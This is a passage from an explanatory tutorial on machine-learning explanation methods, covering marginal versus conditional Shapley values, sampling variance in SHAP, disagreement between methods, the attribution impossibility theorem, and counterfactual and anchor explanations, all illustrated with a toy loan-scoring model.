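The two columns differ only when D alone is known. Marginal sampling then draws B from the whole population and gets 0.5 on average. Conditional sampling draws only from people with D = 1, all of whom have B = 1, so it gets 1. Averaged over the two orders, the marginal values are 0.5 for B and 0 for D. The conditional values are 0.25 each, so D gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

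D would still get credit if it were an imperfect copy of B. If D matched B for 90% of people, v(S) would be 0.9 when only D is known, and the conditional values would be 0.3 for B and 0.2 for D.

Correlation can also bring the conditional values of features that the model does use closer together. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) study the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ for an input of (1, 1, 1), where each feature is normally distributed with mean 0. The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations. If x₂ and x₃ have variance 1 and correlation ρ, their conditional values are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, which both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

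### The case for marginal values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values. Because these are hard to calculate, they approximated them with marginal ones by assuming that the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal values in the first place, because an attribution describes how a program's inputs affect its output. One can set an input to any value and leave the others alone, even if the characteristics they describe always go together in real life. Setting D to 1 has no effect on B, so the remaining inputs should keep their ordinary distribution. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional values more accurately.

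Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed reference because conditional values can mislead a fairness audit. If a lender leaves out of its model a feature it must not use, conditional values may still give that feature a large number, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model depends on it. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, and the trained model did not use seven of them. Conditional values gave nonzero numbers to the unused features, while a fixed reference gave them 0.

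Chen and colleagues tested marginal and conditional Shapley values on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value. They then set up to ten features to their population means, one at a time in ranked order. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted log odds of default far more than the conditional ranking did. This was nearly inevitable because the log odds are a linear function of the features, so setting a feature to its mean lowers them by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly its marginal value. The experiment still confirms that an applicant who uses conditional values can end up changing features that make no difference to the model's prediction.

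### Unrealistic inputs

The main objection to marginal values is that they require the model's output for combinations of features that never occur. Chen and colleagues quote the phrase "impossible data points" for these. A fixed reference has the same problem. With either method, explaining a prediction for a pregnant woman may require running the model on a pregnant man.

In the loan example, suppose everyone in the population with a missed payment also has a low income. The Shapley calculation with the all-zero reference still uses the model's scores for applicants with a missed payment but no low income, which are 30 and 36. Now suppose the lender switches to a model that gives these nonexistent applicants 130 and 136 and everyone else the same score as before. No real applicant's score changes, but the missed payment's value rises from 35 to 85 and low income's falls from 35 to −15.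 The conditional values stay the same because they average only over people who exist.

A dishonest developer can exploit the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminate on real data but not on these inputs, so the resulting explanations look harmless.

Even an honest developer can't control what a neural network does with inputs unlike its training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the explanation method replaces the word with a placeholder. The model never saw this placeholder during that training, so its output depends largely on its starting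 weights and the random seed. The explanation therefore partly reflects chance, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

One remedy is to add a second copy of each training example with most of its words hidden, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to the model. This reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. The remedy only helps someone who can retrain the model, and the retrained model is different from the one already in use.

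### The case for conditional values

Conditional values avoid most unrealistic inputs by construction. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that treating dependent features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. Janzing and colleagues oppose the use of conditional values as an "improvement", but the two sides mean different things by "wrong". Aas and colleagues take the conditional value to be the true one. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports an argument for this view, that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. For example, someone who knows that D = 1 and that D always equals B should expect the model to output 1, but the marginal calculation uses 0.5.

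Conditional values are also more useful to people who want to learn about the world rather than the model. Chen and colleagues took gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and leave out the others. Ranking the genes by the average size of their conditional values recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by marginal values. The Lasso's choice within a correlated group is partly arbitrary, so a biologist looking for genes to test would want to know about the ones it left out. An alternative is to use a model that spreads its coefficients across correlated genes, which Chen and colleagues found improved the marginal values.

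The same spreading of credit can reveal that a model's inputs act as a proxy for a feature it was not given. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Its conditional values assigned substantial importance to body mass index, which was not an input but is correlated with some of the inputs. A regulator might want to see this if the omitted feature were ethnicity, though Chen and colleagues admit that the regulator could also check the correlations directly.

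They conclude that marginal values are better for explaining a model and conditional values for explaining the data. This favours marginal values for the refused applicant, because the lender's model made the decision. Marginal values are less useful when the model behaves erratically on unrealistic inputs, because they then describe the model accurately in cases that nobody cares about.

### Estimating conditional values

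Marginal values need only a sample of real people, while conditional values need the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, for every subset of features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this distribution is typically unknown. One can instead average the output for people in the data who match the applicant on the known features, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* points out that there may be very few of them. If one known feature is a height of 5.879 feet, the applicant may be the only match.

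Sundararajan and Najmi show that every feature gets the same value in the extreme case where none of the applicant's feature values occurs elsewhere in the data. Once any feature is known, the applicant is the only match, so v(S) equals the model's prediction for them. The first feature in each order therefore gets the whole difference, and averaging over orders splits it equally. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the measurements in the diabetes data produced this result, even though the model used only three of the ten features.

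Researchers therefore accept approximate matches, assume that the features follow a known distribution such as the normal, or train a second model to estimate the missing values. Each approach can introduce errors that are hard to measure, because the true conditional values are known only in artificial examples.

TreeSHAP has versions for both kinds of value. The original, which averages over a tree's branches, gives a rough estimate of the conditional values. Another version takes a set of reference cases and calculates the marginal values exactly. Two people may therefore report different "TreeSHAP values" for the same prediction. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the marginal version by default and discussing the conditional one when the correlation between features is meaningful, for example when one column is calculated from another.

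### Using causes in the real world

Neither approach accounts for which features cause which. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a value function that does. It is the expected output if someone intervened in the real world to set the known features to their values, allowing for the effects on the other features. If B determines D, changing D does not affect B, so B gets 0.5 and D gets 0. If D determines B, changing D changes the output through B, so each gets 0.25.

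Another proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, uses the conditional value function but averages over only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If D determines B, only the order D, B remains, so D gets the full 0.5 and B, the only feature the model uses, gets 0. All of these numbers are correct under their assumptions, but computing them requires a causal diagram of the features, which most applications lack.

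### Repeated runs of the same method

Even with a fixed method and population, the numbers can vary because the computer uses only a sample of that population. In the loan example with marginal values, a random sample of 100 reference applicants gives low income a value of 21.25 with a standard error of about 2.2. That is fairly accurate, but the missed payment has the same true value, so which of the two ranks higher is random, and their order differs between almost half of all pairs of runs.

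In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this on real data. They trained five types of model on four datasets: two on credit, one on income and one on diabetes. They ran SHAP five times, each time with a different sample of 100 reference cases, and compared every pair of runs. SHAP's tutorials often use samples of this size.

The changes were small in absolute terms but often affected the ranking of the features. For a transformer, a type of neural network, between 24% and 30% of pairs of runs on three of the datasets had top-three features that differed by more than a threshold based on randomly shuffled rankings. The share was 49% on Give Me Some Credit, a lending dataset with 45,000 cases, where even the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs. By contrast, on the smaller credit dataset and the diabetes data, the usual top feature stayed on top in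 about 96–97% of runs.

Features with nearly equal values can swap places after a slight change, even when the standard error is small. Confident predictions did not always have stable explanations. Some of the variation may come from KernelSHAP's random choice of feature subsets, which the experiment did not fully control, rather than from the reference sample.

K-means clustering can replace the random sample with a fixed summary made up of a small number of typical reference cases. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs, but it also changes the reference. On Give Me Some Credit, between 78% and 90% of the K-means explanations differed from those based on the full training data by more than the threshold for the top three features. For a decision tree, the figure was 89%, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples.

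Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread. This can be slow, as one run over 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a modern graphics processor, but a single refused applicant would take far less time. A larger reference sample would also help. With 1,000 reference applicants instead of 100, the standard error in the loan example falls from 2.2 to 0.7, though the order of the two tied features would still be random.

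### Disagreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of how often methods disagree. The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the numbers themselves, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They were concerned about differences in the top features, their order and their signs.

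Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They used two tables of data, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. One table held seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on this table, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. For the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words.

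On the photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored patches of the image, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels.

Some of this disagreement is expected, because the gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input measure contributions. On the tables, the methods within each pair agreed closely, but they disagreed strongly with those in the other pair. A feature's sensitivity and contribution can correctly have opposite signs. In the loan model, a short address history has a gradient of +6 for everyone, but its marginal contribution is −3 for someone with a long address history.

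In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) checked explanations against a known answer. They trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that behaves chaotically and is a standard test case in weather research. They then derived the correct sensitivities and contributions from the equations, without using the network. The sensitivities differed from the contributions, which confirms that the two families of methods have different targets. The network's forecasts were almost perfect, but its explanations could be furthest from the correct ones where it forecast best, so an accurate model hasn't necessarily learned the right relationships.

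Sarpong and Commey suggest confirming that two methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, comparing their references and value functions, and measuring each method's approximation error by running it with a larger budget, before concluding that the methods really disagree. In the loan example, LIME gives low income 44 and the Shapley value is 35. The two methods pass all of these checks, since both use the score, the same three features and the all-zero reference, and neither involves sampling, so the difference comes from LIME's weights.

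Few practitioners seem to work this way. Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

### Retrained models and the collinearity theorem

Retraining the model can also change the numbers. Suppose the lender from the earlier example retrains its model and the new one outputs D instead of B. Since D is an exact copy of B, the two models make the same predictions for everyone. But for the applicant, the marginal value of B falls from 0.5 to 0, and that of D rises from 0 to 0.5.

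Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can avoid this problem. The theorem is about collinear features, meaning features that are strongly correlated with one another, and it uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for it is larger.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
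- A ranking is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of values that add up.

The theorem also assumes that, for any two collinear features, the training procedure can produce one model in which the first has the larger attribution and another in which the second does. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property.

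The proof considers two collinear features, B and D. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say B above D. If the ranking is also stable, B is above D for every model. But by assumption, D has the larger attribution in some model, and a faithful ranking would put D above B for that model. So the ranking can't be faithful to every model. The same argument works if D is above B. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer, using the proof language Lean.

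The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption, so it matters in practice how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues report unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. They argue that the assumption holds for any training procedure that involves chance and treats the correlated features alike. It fails if training always produces the same model, or if the procedure has a built-in preference for one feature.

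The size of the effect depends on the type of model. A Lasso may give one feature all the attribution and the other none. In a random forest, which trains its trees independently, the two attributions become almost equal as the number of trees grows. For gradient boosting, where each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, an idealised formula predicts that the favoured feature will get 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much as the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 5.3 times as much. The formula can greatly overstate the imbalance: in the same paper's experiments, the trees used the favoured feature about 2 times as often as the other when each tree had a single split, and 1.3 times as often when trees had depth 3.

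The theorem applies when someone draws a conclusion from a feature ranking that is meant to hold for more than one model, such as "income matters more than debt in predicting default". It does not show that attribution values for one fixed model are unreliable. If the lender has a single model and never retrains it, stability is not an issue, and sorting the features by their exact attribution values gives a faithful ranking, which is complete unless there are ties.

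Caraker and colleagues state the theorem for global importance, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset. The proof doesn't use the averaging, so it also covers the values for a single applicant, provided that retraining can reverse their order for that applicant, as with B and D above.

Instead of ranking every pair of features, they train many models, average the size of the SHAP values across them and report a tie when the difference is too small to trust. For B and D, averaging the two models gives 0.25 each, which happens to equal the conditional values. They report that fewer than 1% of rankings flip when they use 25 or more models. This is a sensible way to study which features are predictive in general, but it is less suitable for the refused applicant, whose refusal came from one model. If that model uses B but not D, an average over other models would hide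 this.

### What a report of attribution values should state

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten things that anyone publishing attribution values should report. They offer it as a suggestion, not an agreed standard. Most of the items correspond to a choice that can change the numbers, and for a small model the answers are short. For the loan example with marginal values, they might be:

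| What to report | Loan example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | the lender's formula; the risk score in points, not the decision |
| Features and display | three yes-or-no features; signed values, none left out |
| Reference | all applicants, with each feature independently present in half of them |
| Value function | marginal |
| Orders, path or sampling | all six orders |
| Properties satisfied | completeness, symmetry, zero for unused features, additivity |
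| Approximation error and random seeds | none, because the calculation is exact |
| Check that the values depend on the model | other coefficients give other values |
| Test of faithfulness or stability | setting A, B and C to 0 in turn takes the score from 86 to 36, 16 and 10 |
| Known problems | the values split 30 joint points between A and B, so they do not give the effect of changing one feature |

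Several of these answers take more work with a real model. To check that the values depend on the model, a user can replace its learned parameters with random ones and see whether the explanation changes. If it hardly changes, it can't be evidence of what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey also give a worked example for a credit model with 14 features, explained by the marginal version of TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference cases. Under known problems, they list a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio.

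With that disclosure, a reader knows to be careful about the order of those two features. The checklist includes random seeds and variance for methods that rely on sampling, which would cover the variation that Hwang and colleagues found between runs. It does not include whether the ranking would stay the same after retraining. Anyone who uses attribution values to make a claim about correlated features beyond the one model should retrain the model several times and report how often the order of those features changes.

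## How counterfactuals and anchors explain a prediction

The attribution values 35, 35 and 6 divide up the refused applicant's risk score, so they would be the same whether the lender's threshold for refusal was 50 points or 82. Counterfactuals and anchors explain the decision instead. A counterfactual shows a change that would turn the refusal into a loan, and an anchor gives conditions under which the model would still refuse.

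### Counterfactuals for the refused applicant

Six of the eight possible applicants get the loan, and each of them is an altered version of the refused applicant:

| Features changed from 1 to 0 | Score | Could the applicant drop a change? |
|---|---|---|
| A (low income) | 36 | no |
| B (missed payment) | 36 | no |
| A and C (short address history) | 30 | yes, C |
| B and C | 30 | yes, C |
| A and B | 16 | yes, either one |
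| A, B and C | 10 | yes, C and one of the others |

Changing C alone gives 80, which is still a refusal. If distance means the number of changed features, the two nearest counterfactuals come from changing A alone and changing B alone.

Researchers usually define a counterfactual as the nearest input that gets a different decision, but much of the software returns an input with a different decision without proving that no nearer one exists. A loan applicant who is told "you would have got the loan with a higher income and no missed payment" will probably think that both changes are necessary, even if one would have been enough.

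### Searching by optimisation

Wachter and colleagues treat the search as a minimisation problem. For an input x, a model f and a desired output y′, they look for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is large when the output is far from the desired one, and d is the distance from the original input. The number λ sets how much the output matters compared with the distance. The search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. It can use the same procedures that train a neural network, but it changes the input and keeps the model's weights fixed.

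For the loan, let y′ be 49, just below the threshold, let each feature take any value between 0 and 1, and let d be the sum of the absolute changes. One solution lowers only A. The score is then 36 + 50A, and the best A for a given λ gives a score of 49 + 1/(100λ). The score is 59 with λ = 0.001 and 50 with λ = 0.01, and the applicant is refused in both cases. With λ = 0.1 the score is 49.1, and the applicant gets the loan.

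At that point A is about 0.26, which is meaningless for a yes-or-no feature. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with data on law students, where race was coded as 0 or 1 but the search gave it values such as 0.3 and −0.4. To fix this, they ran the search once with race set to 0 and once with race set to 1, and kept the closer result. For the loan, setting A to 0 gives the score of 36 in the table.

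### Searching for several alternatives

A single counterfactual may be no use to the person who receives it. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for several at once. Their method, DiCE, minimises

average penalty for the wrong decision + λ₁ × average distance from the input − λ₂ × diversity

The penalty is zero once the output is past the threshold by a set margin. Wachter's squared term would penalise a score of 36 for being 13 points below the target, although the applicant gets the loan at either score.

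Diversity is the determinant of a similarity matrix, in which the entry for two counterfactuals at distance d is 1/(1 + d). For a set of just two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

For yes-or-no features, DiCE's distance is the share of features that differ. Suppose it has to find two counterfactuals for the refused applicant, with the weights that Mothilal and colleagues used, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1:

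| Pair of counterfactuals | Average distance from the applicant | Diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| change A; change B | 1/3 | 0.64 | −0.47 |
| change A; change B and C | 1/2 | 0.75 | −0.50 |

The lower total is better, so DiCE's formula ranks the pair with an unnecessary change to the address history higher. With λ₁ = 1, it would rank the two nearest counterfactuals higher. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between diversity and closeness. They add a final step that undoes small unnecessary changes, but this step applies only to continuous features, such as income in dollars.

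### Why a search can miss the nearest counterfactual

A gradient search can get stuck at a worse solution in the loan model. Suppose the distance counts a change in B 1.5 times as much as a change in A. Bringing the score down to 49 takes a change of 0.74 in either feature, which is a distance of 0.74 for A and 1.11 for B. A search that has already lowered B to 0.26 will stay there, even though changing A instead would give a shorter distance. With B this low, most of the 30 joint points are gone, so lowering A removes only 27.8 points per unit of distance. Lowering B removes 50 points per unit of B, or 33.3 per unit of distance. Every small step towards the better solution therefore increases the total distance.

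Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result. This makes a bad result less likely but does not guarantee that the result is the nearest counterfactual.

Other searches stop early to save time. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) describes one that removes words from a text, always continuing with the most promising set. For a linear model, it finds the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. For other models, it may reach its search limit before finding a set that works, and any set it does find may include words that didn't need to be removed.

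Tree ensembles are also a problem for gradient methods because their output changes in steps. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine et al., 2026) reports that approximate searches on these models regularly produce changes far larger than necessary, sometimes more than ten times as large. The errors can also be uneven, so that one applicant is told to make nearly the smallest change that would work and another is told to make a much larger change than necessary.

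Some methods find the nearest counterfactual exactly. A tree tests only whether a feature is above or below certain thresholds, so all values between two neighbouring thresholds give the same output. This leaves a finite number of combinations, and Khouna and colleagues use a constraint solver to find the nearest counterfactual without trying them all. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact method for neural networks. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) uses a solver to check whether any counterfactual lies within a given distance, then narrows down the smallest such distance by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. Ten halvings shrink that range by a factor of about a thousand.

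*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares how many features different methods change to explain 3,755 predictions of boosted trees on 21 datasets. A random-search version of DiCE changed 2.3 features on average, and Growing Spheres, which samples points at increasing distances from the input, changed 3.5. A method that guarantees every change is necessary changed 2.0. Wachter's method changed 20.6, but the comparison is unfair to it because it minimises the total size of the changes, not their number.

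### The choice of distance

"Nearest" depends on how a method measures distance. Counting changed features treats a pay rise of £1 like one of £20,000. Adding up the sizes of the changes requires a common scale for pounds, years and yes-or-no answers. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the population median:

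d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A change therefore counts as small if the feature varies widely in the population.

Their law-school example shows how much the choice of distance matters. A neural network predicts first-year grades from a student's earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. It predicts a slightly above-average result for a white student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With the plain squared distance, the counterfactual that makes the prediction exactly average has a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. The grade average changes so much because grade averages span a narrower range than exam scores. The MAD formula keeps the grade average at 3.1 and lowers the exam score to 34. For another student, the plain distance produced a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual scale.

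How much a feature varies in the population is a poor guide to how hard it is to change. Mothilal and colleagues point out that a degree is hard to obtain even if many people have one. By default, DiCE counts any change of category as a distance of 1, but users can set their own weights.

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 20 people to choose between pairs of altered loan applications. Participants preferred the application closer to the original, by a standard scaled distance, in only about 64% of cases. This distance disagreed with another measure on every pair, so the figure might be higher for ordinary pairs. In a second study with 41 participants, a model predicted 84% of choices by learning how hard each person found each kind of change and how large a change they would accept. Both studies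 used hypothetical applications, but they suggest that no single distance suits everyone.

### Changes that people cannot make

A counterfactual can be close to the input and still be impossible. Mothilal and colleagues examined changes in education among DiCE's counterfactuals and found that more than a third were infeasible. Most of these gave someone a higher degree without increasing their age.

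An action that changes one feature can also change another. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, consider a lender that uses income and length of employment. An applicant who takes a better-paid job may reach the recommended income but still be refused, because their length of employment has gone back to zero. Someone who waits for a pay rise may need less than the recommended income, because they will have been in their job longer by then.

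Khouna and colleagues deal with some of these problems by adding constraints to the search. A user can fix a feature, allow it to change in only one direction, or exclude inputs that an outlier detector flags as too unusual. These constraints may leave no solution. For example, if the refused applicant can't change their income or payment record, there is no counterfactual, because changing the address history alone still leads to refusal.

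A counterfactual can be informative even when the change it describes is impossible. For one defendant in data on reoffending, DiCE found that changing only her race from African-American to Caucasian would change the prediction. This shows that the model's prediction for her depends on race. But as Wachter and colleagues explain, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways the decision could change.

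### Anchors, precision and coverage

To decide whether a rule that fits the input is an anchor, Ribeiro and colleagues test it on randomly altered versions of that input. If z is one of these versions, then for a rule R

precision(R) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies R)

coverage(R) = P(z satisfies R)

where f(x) is the decision for the original input. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision, and coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it. A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen level, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95.

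If each loan feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others, the possible rules are:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 1/4 | 1 |
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 1 | 1/4 |
| A and C | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B and C | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1/8 |

Two rules reach 0.95. "A and B" is the better explanation because it covers twice as many applicants as "A, B and C", which describes only the refused applicant.

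### How the anchor search works

The number of possible rules doubles with each feature, so a search cannot test them all on a large model. Ribeiro and colleagues build rules up one condition at a time:

1. Start with the rule that has no conditions.
2. Make candidate rules by adding one more condition that the input satisfies.
3. For each candidate, draw random inputs that satisfy it, run the model on them and estimate the precision.
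4. Keep the ten candidates with the highest precision.
5. Test whether any of these reaches a precision of 0.95. Of those that do, remember the one with the highest coverage.
6. Go back to step 2, ignoring any candidate whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor so far. Stop when there are no candidates left.

Running the model in step 3 takes most of the computation, so the search draws few samples for rules that are clearly bad. It puts a confidence interval around each rule's estimate. To find the single best rule, it draws more samples for the rule with the highest estimate and for whichever other rule has the highest upper limit. It stops when the other rule's upper limit is at most 0.1 above the first rule's lower limit. A similar procedure selects the best ten.

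The tolerance of 0.1 is necessary because some rules tie. In the loan example, "A" and "B" both have a precision of exactly 1/2, so no amount of sampling could show that one is better.

The test in step 5 also uses confidence limits. A rule passes if its lower limit is above 0.95 and fails if its upper limit is below 0.95. Otherwise the search draws more samples. If a rule's true precision were only 0.95, the chance that 59 randomly sampled applicants in a row would all be refused would be just under 5%, which gives a rough idea of how many samples are needed. Every applicant sampled for "A and B" is refused, so the rule passes, but it takes somewhat more than 59 samples because the algorithm's limits have to allow for testing many rules.

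For the refused applicant, the search first tries "A", "B" and "C", and none passes. It then tries the three pairs, and "A and B" passes with a coverage of 1/4. Adding a condition can never increase coverage, so the search returns "A and B" without testing "A, B and C".

Keeping ten rules lets the search recover from a poor early choice, though it can still miss the anchor with the highest coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues' explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes, but Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) report in *MAnchors* that some can take hours. They store partly built rules from earlier explanations and adapt them to new inputs, which sped up explanations of the language model Llama 3 (8B) by a factor of 8.74.

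### The inputs used to test an anchor

A rule's precision depends on which inputs the search draws. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features in the rule fixed and copy the rest from real rows. For text, they replace the other words with similar ones, and for images they cover the remaining patches with parts of another picture.

Suppose that 96% of loan applicants have a recent missed payment, independently of their income. The rule "A" then has a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.5, while "A and B" has a coverage of 0.48. The search would return "low income" as the anchor and leave out the missed payment, even though the applicant would get the loan without it. The rule is correct for 96% of the people it covers, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the payment record doesn't matter.

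*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) uses a logical solver to check such rules against all possible inputs and finds that most have exceptions. The precision estimates can still be correct, because the exceptions may be rare or absent among the inputs that the search samples.

Anchors can also become too specific to be useful. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a model gives a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his details would alter the prediction, so the anchor needs nine of his twelve features and applies to hardly anyone else.

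### What each form of explanation leaves out

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) contrasts explanations of why a model made a decision with counterfactuals, which show what would have to change. Attribution values and anchors are both explanations of "why", but they answer different questions. The differences are easier to see if the lender raises its threshold from 50 to 82, so that only the applicant with all three features gets a refusal:

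| Form of explanation | Question it answers | Threshold 50 | Threshold 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution values | How much did each feature contribute to the score? | 35, 35, 6 | 35, 35, 6 |
| Nearest counterfactuals | What is the smallest change that would get the loan? | change A or B | change A, B or C |
| Anchor | Which conditions are enough for a refusal? | A and B | A, B and C |

With the higher threshold, the short address history still has the smallest attribution value, but removing it would be enough to get the loan, which the attribution values alone would not show.

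The counterfactuals do reveal it, but they don't rank the features. They list the three changes without showing that changing C lowers the score by 6 points, while changing either of the others lowers it by 50. The anchor lists its conditions without magnitudes. It also doesn't show what the model decides when one of them fails, since the model might refuse such an applicant for another reason.

A counterfactual normally describes only one altered input, so it may no longer hold if another of the applicant's features also changes. Ignatiev and colleagues add a list of features that must keep their current values, which guarantees the new decision however the other features change. In the original loan model, this list is empty if the applicant changes A, because nobody without a low income scores more than 36. In the researchers' tests on boosted trees, an average of 58% of the features could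 vary freely.

### Choosing between valid explanations

Many predictions have several equally good explanations. The refused applicant has two nearest counterfactuals. An applicant with none of the three features has two equally good anchors, "no low income" and "no missed payment", each of which guarantees the loan and has a coverage of 1/2. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list every nearest counterfactual for each of their boosted-tree predictions, measuring distance by the number of changed features and treating values between neighbouring thresholds as the same. For the 3,327 predictions where the listing finished within five minutes, the median was 19 counterfactuals and the maximum was 17,697.

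Whoever provides the explanation can take advantage of this. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender, Bob, who tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She would also have got it if she had identified as male, with no other change. Bob claims to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, but he gives Alice the one with two changes to hide the model's use of gender.

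He could also choose the measure of distance after seeing the results. In another of their examples, the counterfactual with the fewest changes alters income and gender, while the top-ranked one under a standard scaled distance alters income, type of employment and age. Hinns and colleagues find that even an auditor with full access to the procedure can struggle to detect this kind of selection. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures, which would need a rule for breaking ties.

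Giving people several counterfactuals leaves the provider less room to choose which to show, and Wachter and colleagues think it is often more helpful than giving only the nearest. But Barocas and colleagues warn that a recipient with enough counterfactuals could reconstruct the model, which a lender may want to keep secret. In the loan example, two can be enough. Suppose the applicant learns that the only nearest counterfactuals are changing A alone and changing B alone, and assumes that removing a risk factor never hurts. They can then work out the lender's decision for all eight possible applicants.

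## Describing the effect of several features at once

A model with d features has d attribution values for each prediction, whereas a single counterfactual or anchor usually involves only some of them. But Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that several anchors or counterfactuals can be equally valid for the same prediction.

To compare lengths fairly, one has to count all of them. Two definitions make this precise:

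- A minimal sufficient set is a set of features whose current values guarantee the decision, and from which none can be dropped.
- A minimal change set is a set of features that can be changed to alter the decision, and from which none can be dropped.

The refused loan applicant has one minimal sufficient set, which contains low income and the missed payment. There are two minimal change sets, each containing one of those features. The full list of sets is therefore as short as the list of three attribution values. With more features, the two lists can differ greatly in length.

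### Nine features and three models

Suppose a model has nine yes-or-no features, all equal to 1 for the case in question, and the reference has all nine equal to 0. Each of the following models outputs 1 for this case and 0 for the reference:

| The model outputs 1 if | Attribution values | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| all nine features are 1 | 1/9 each | one set of nine | nine sets of one |
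| any one feature is 1 | 1/9 each | nine sets of one | one set of nine |
| at least five features are 1 | 1/9 each | 126 sets of five | 126 sets of five |

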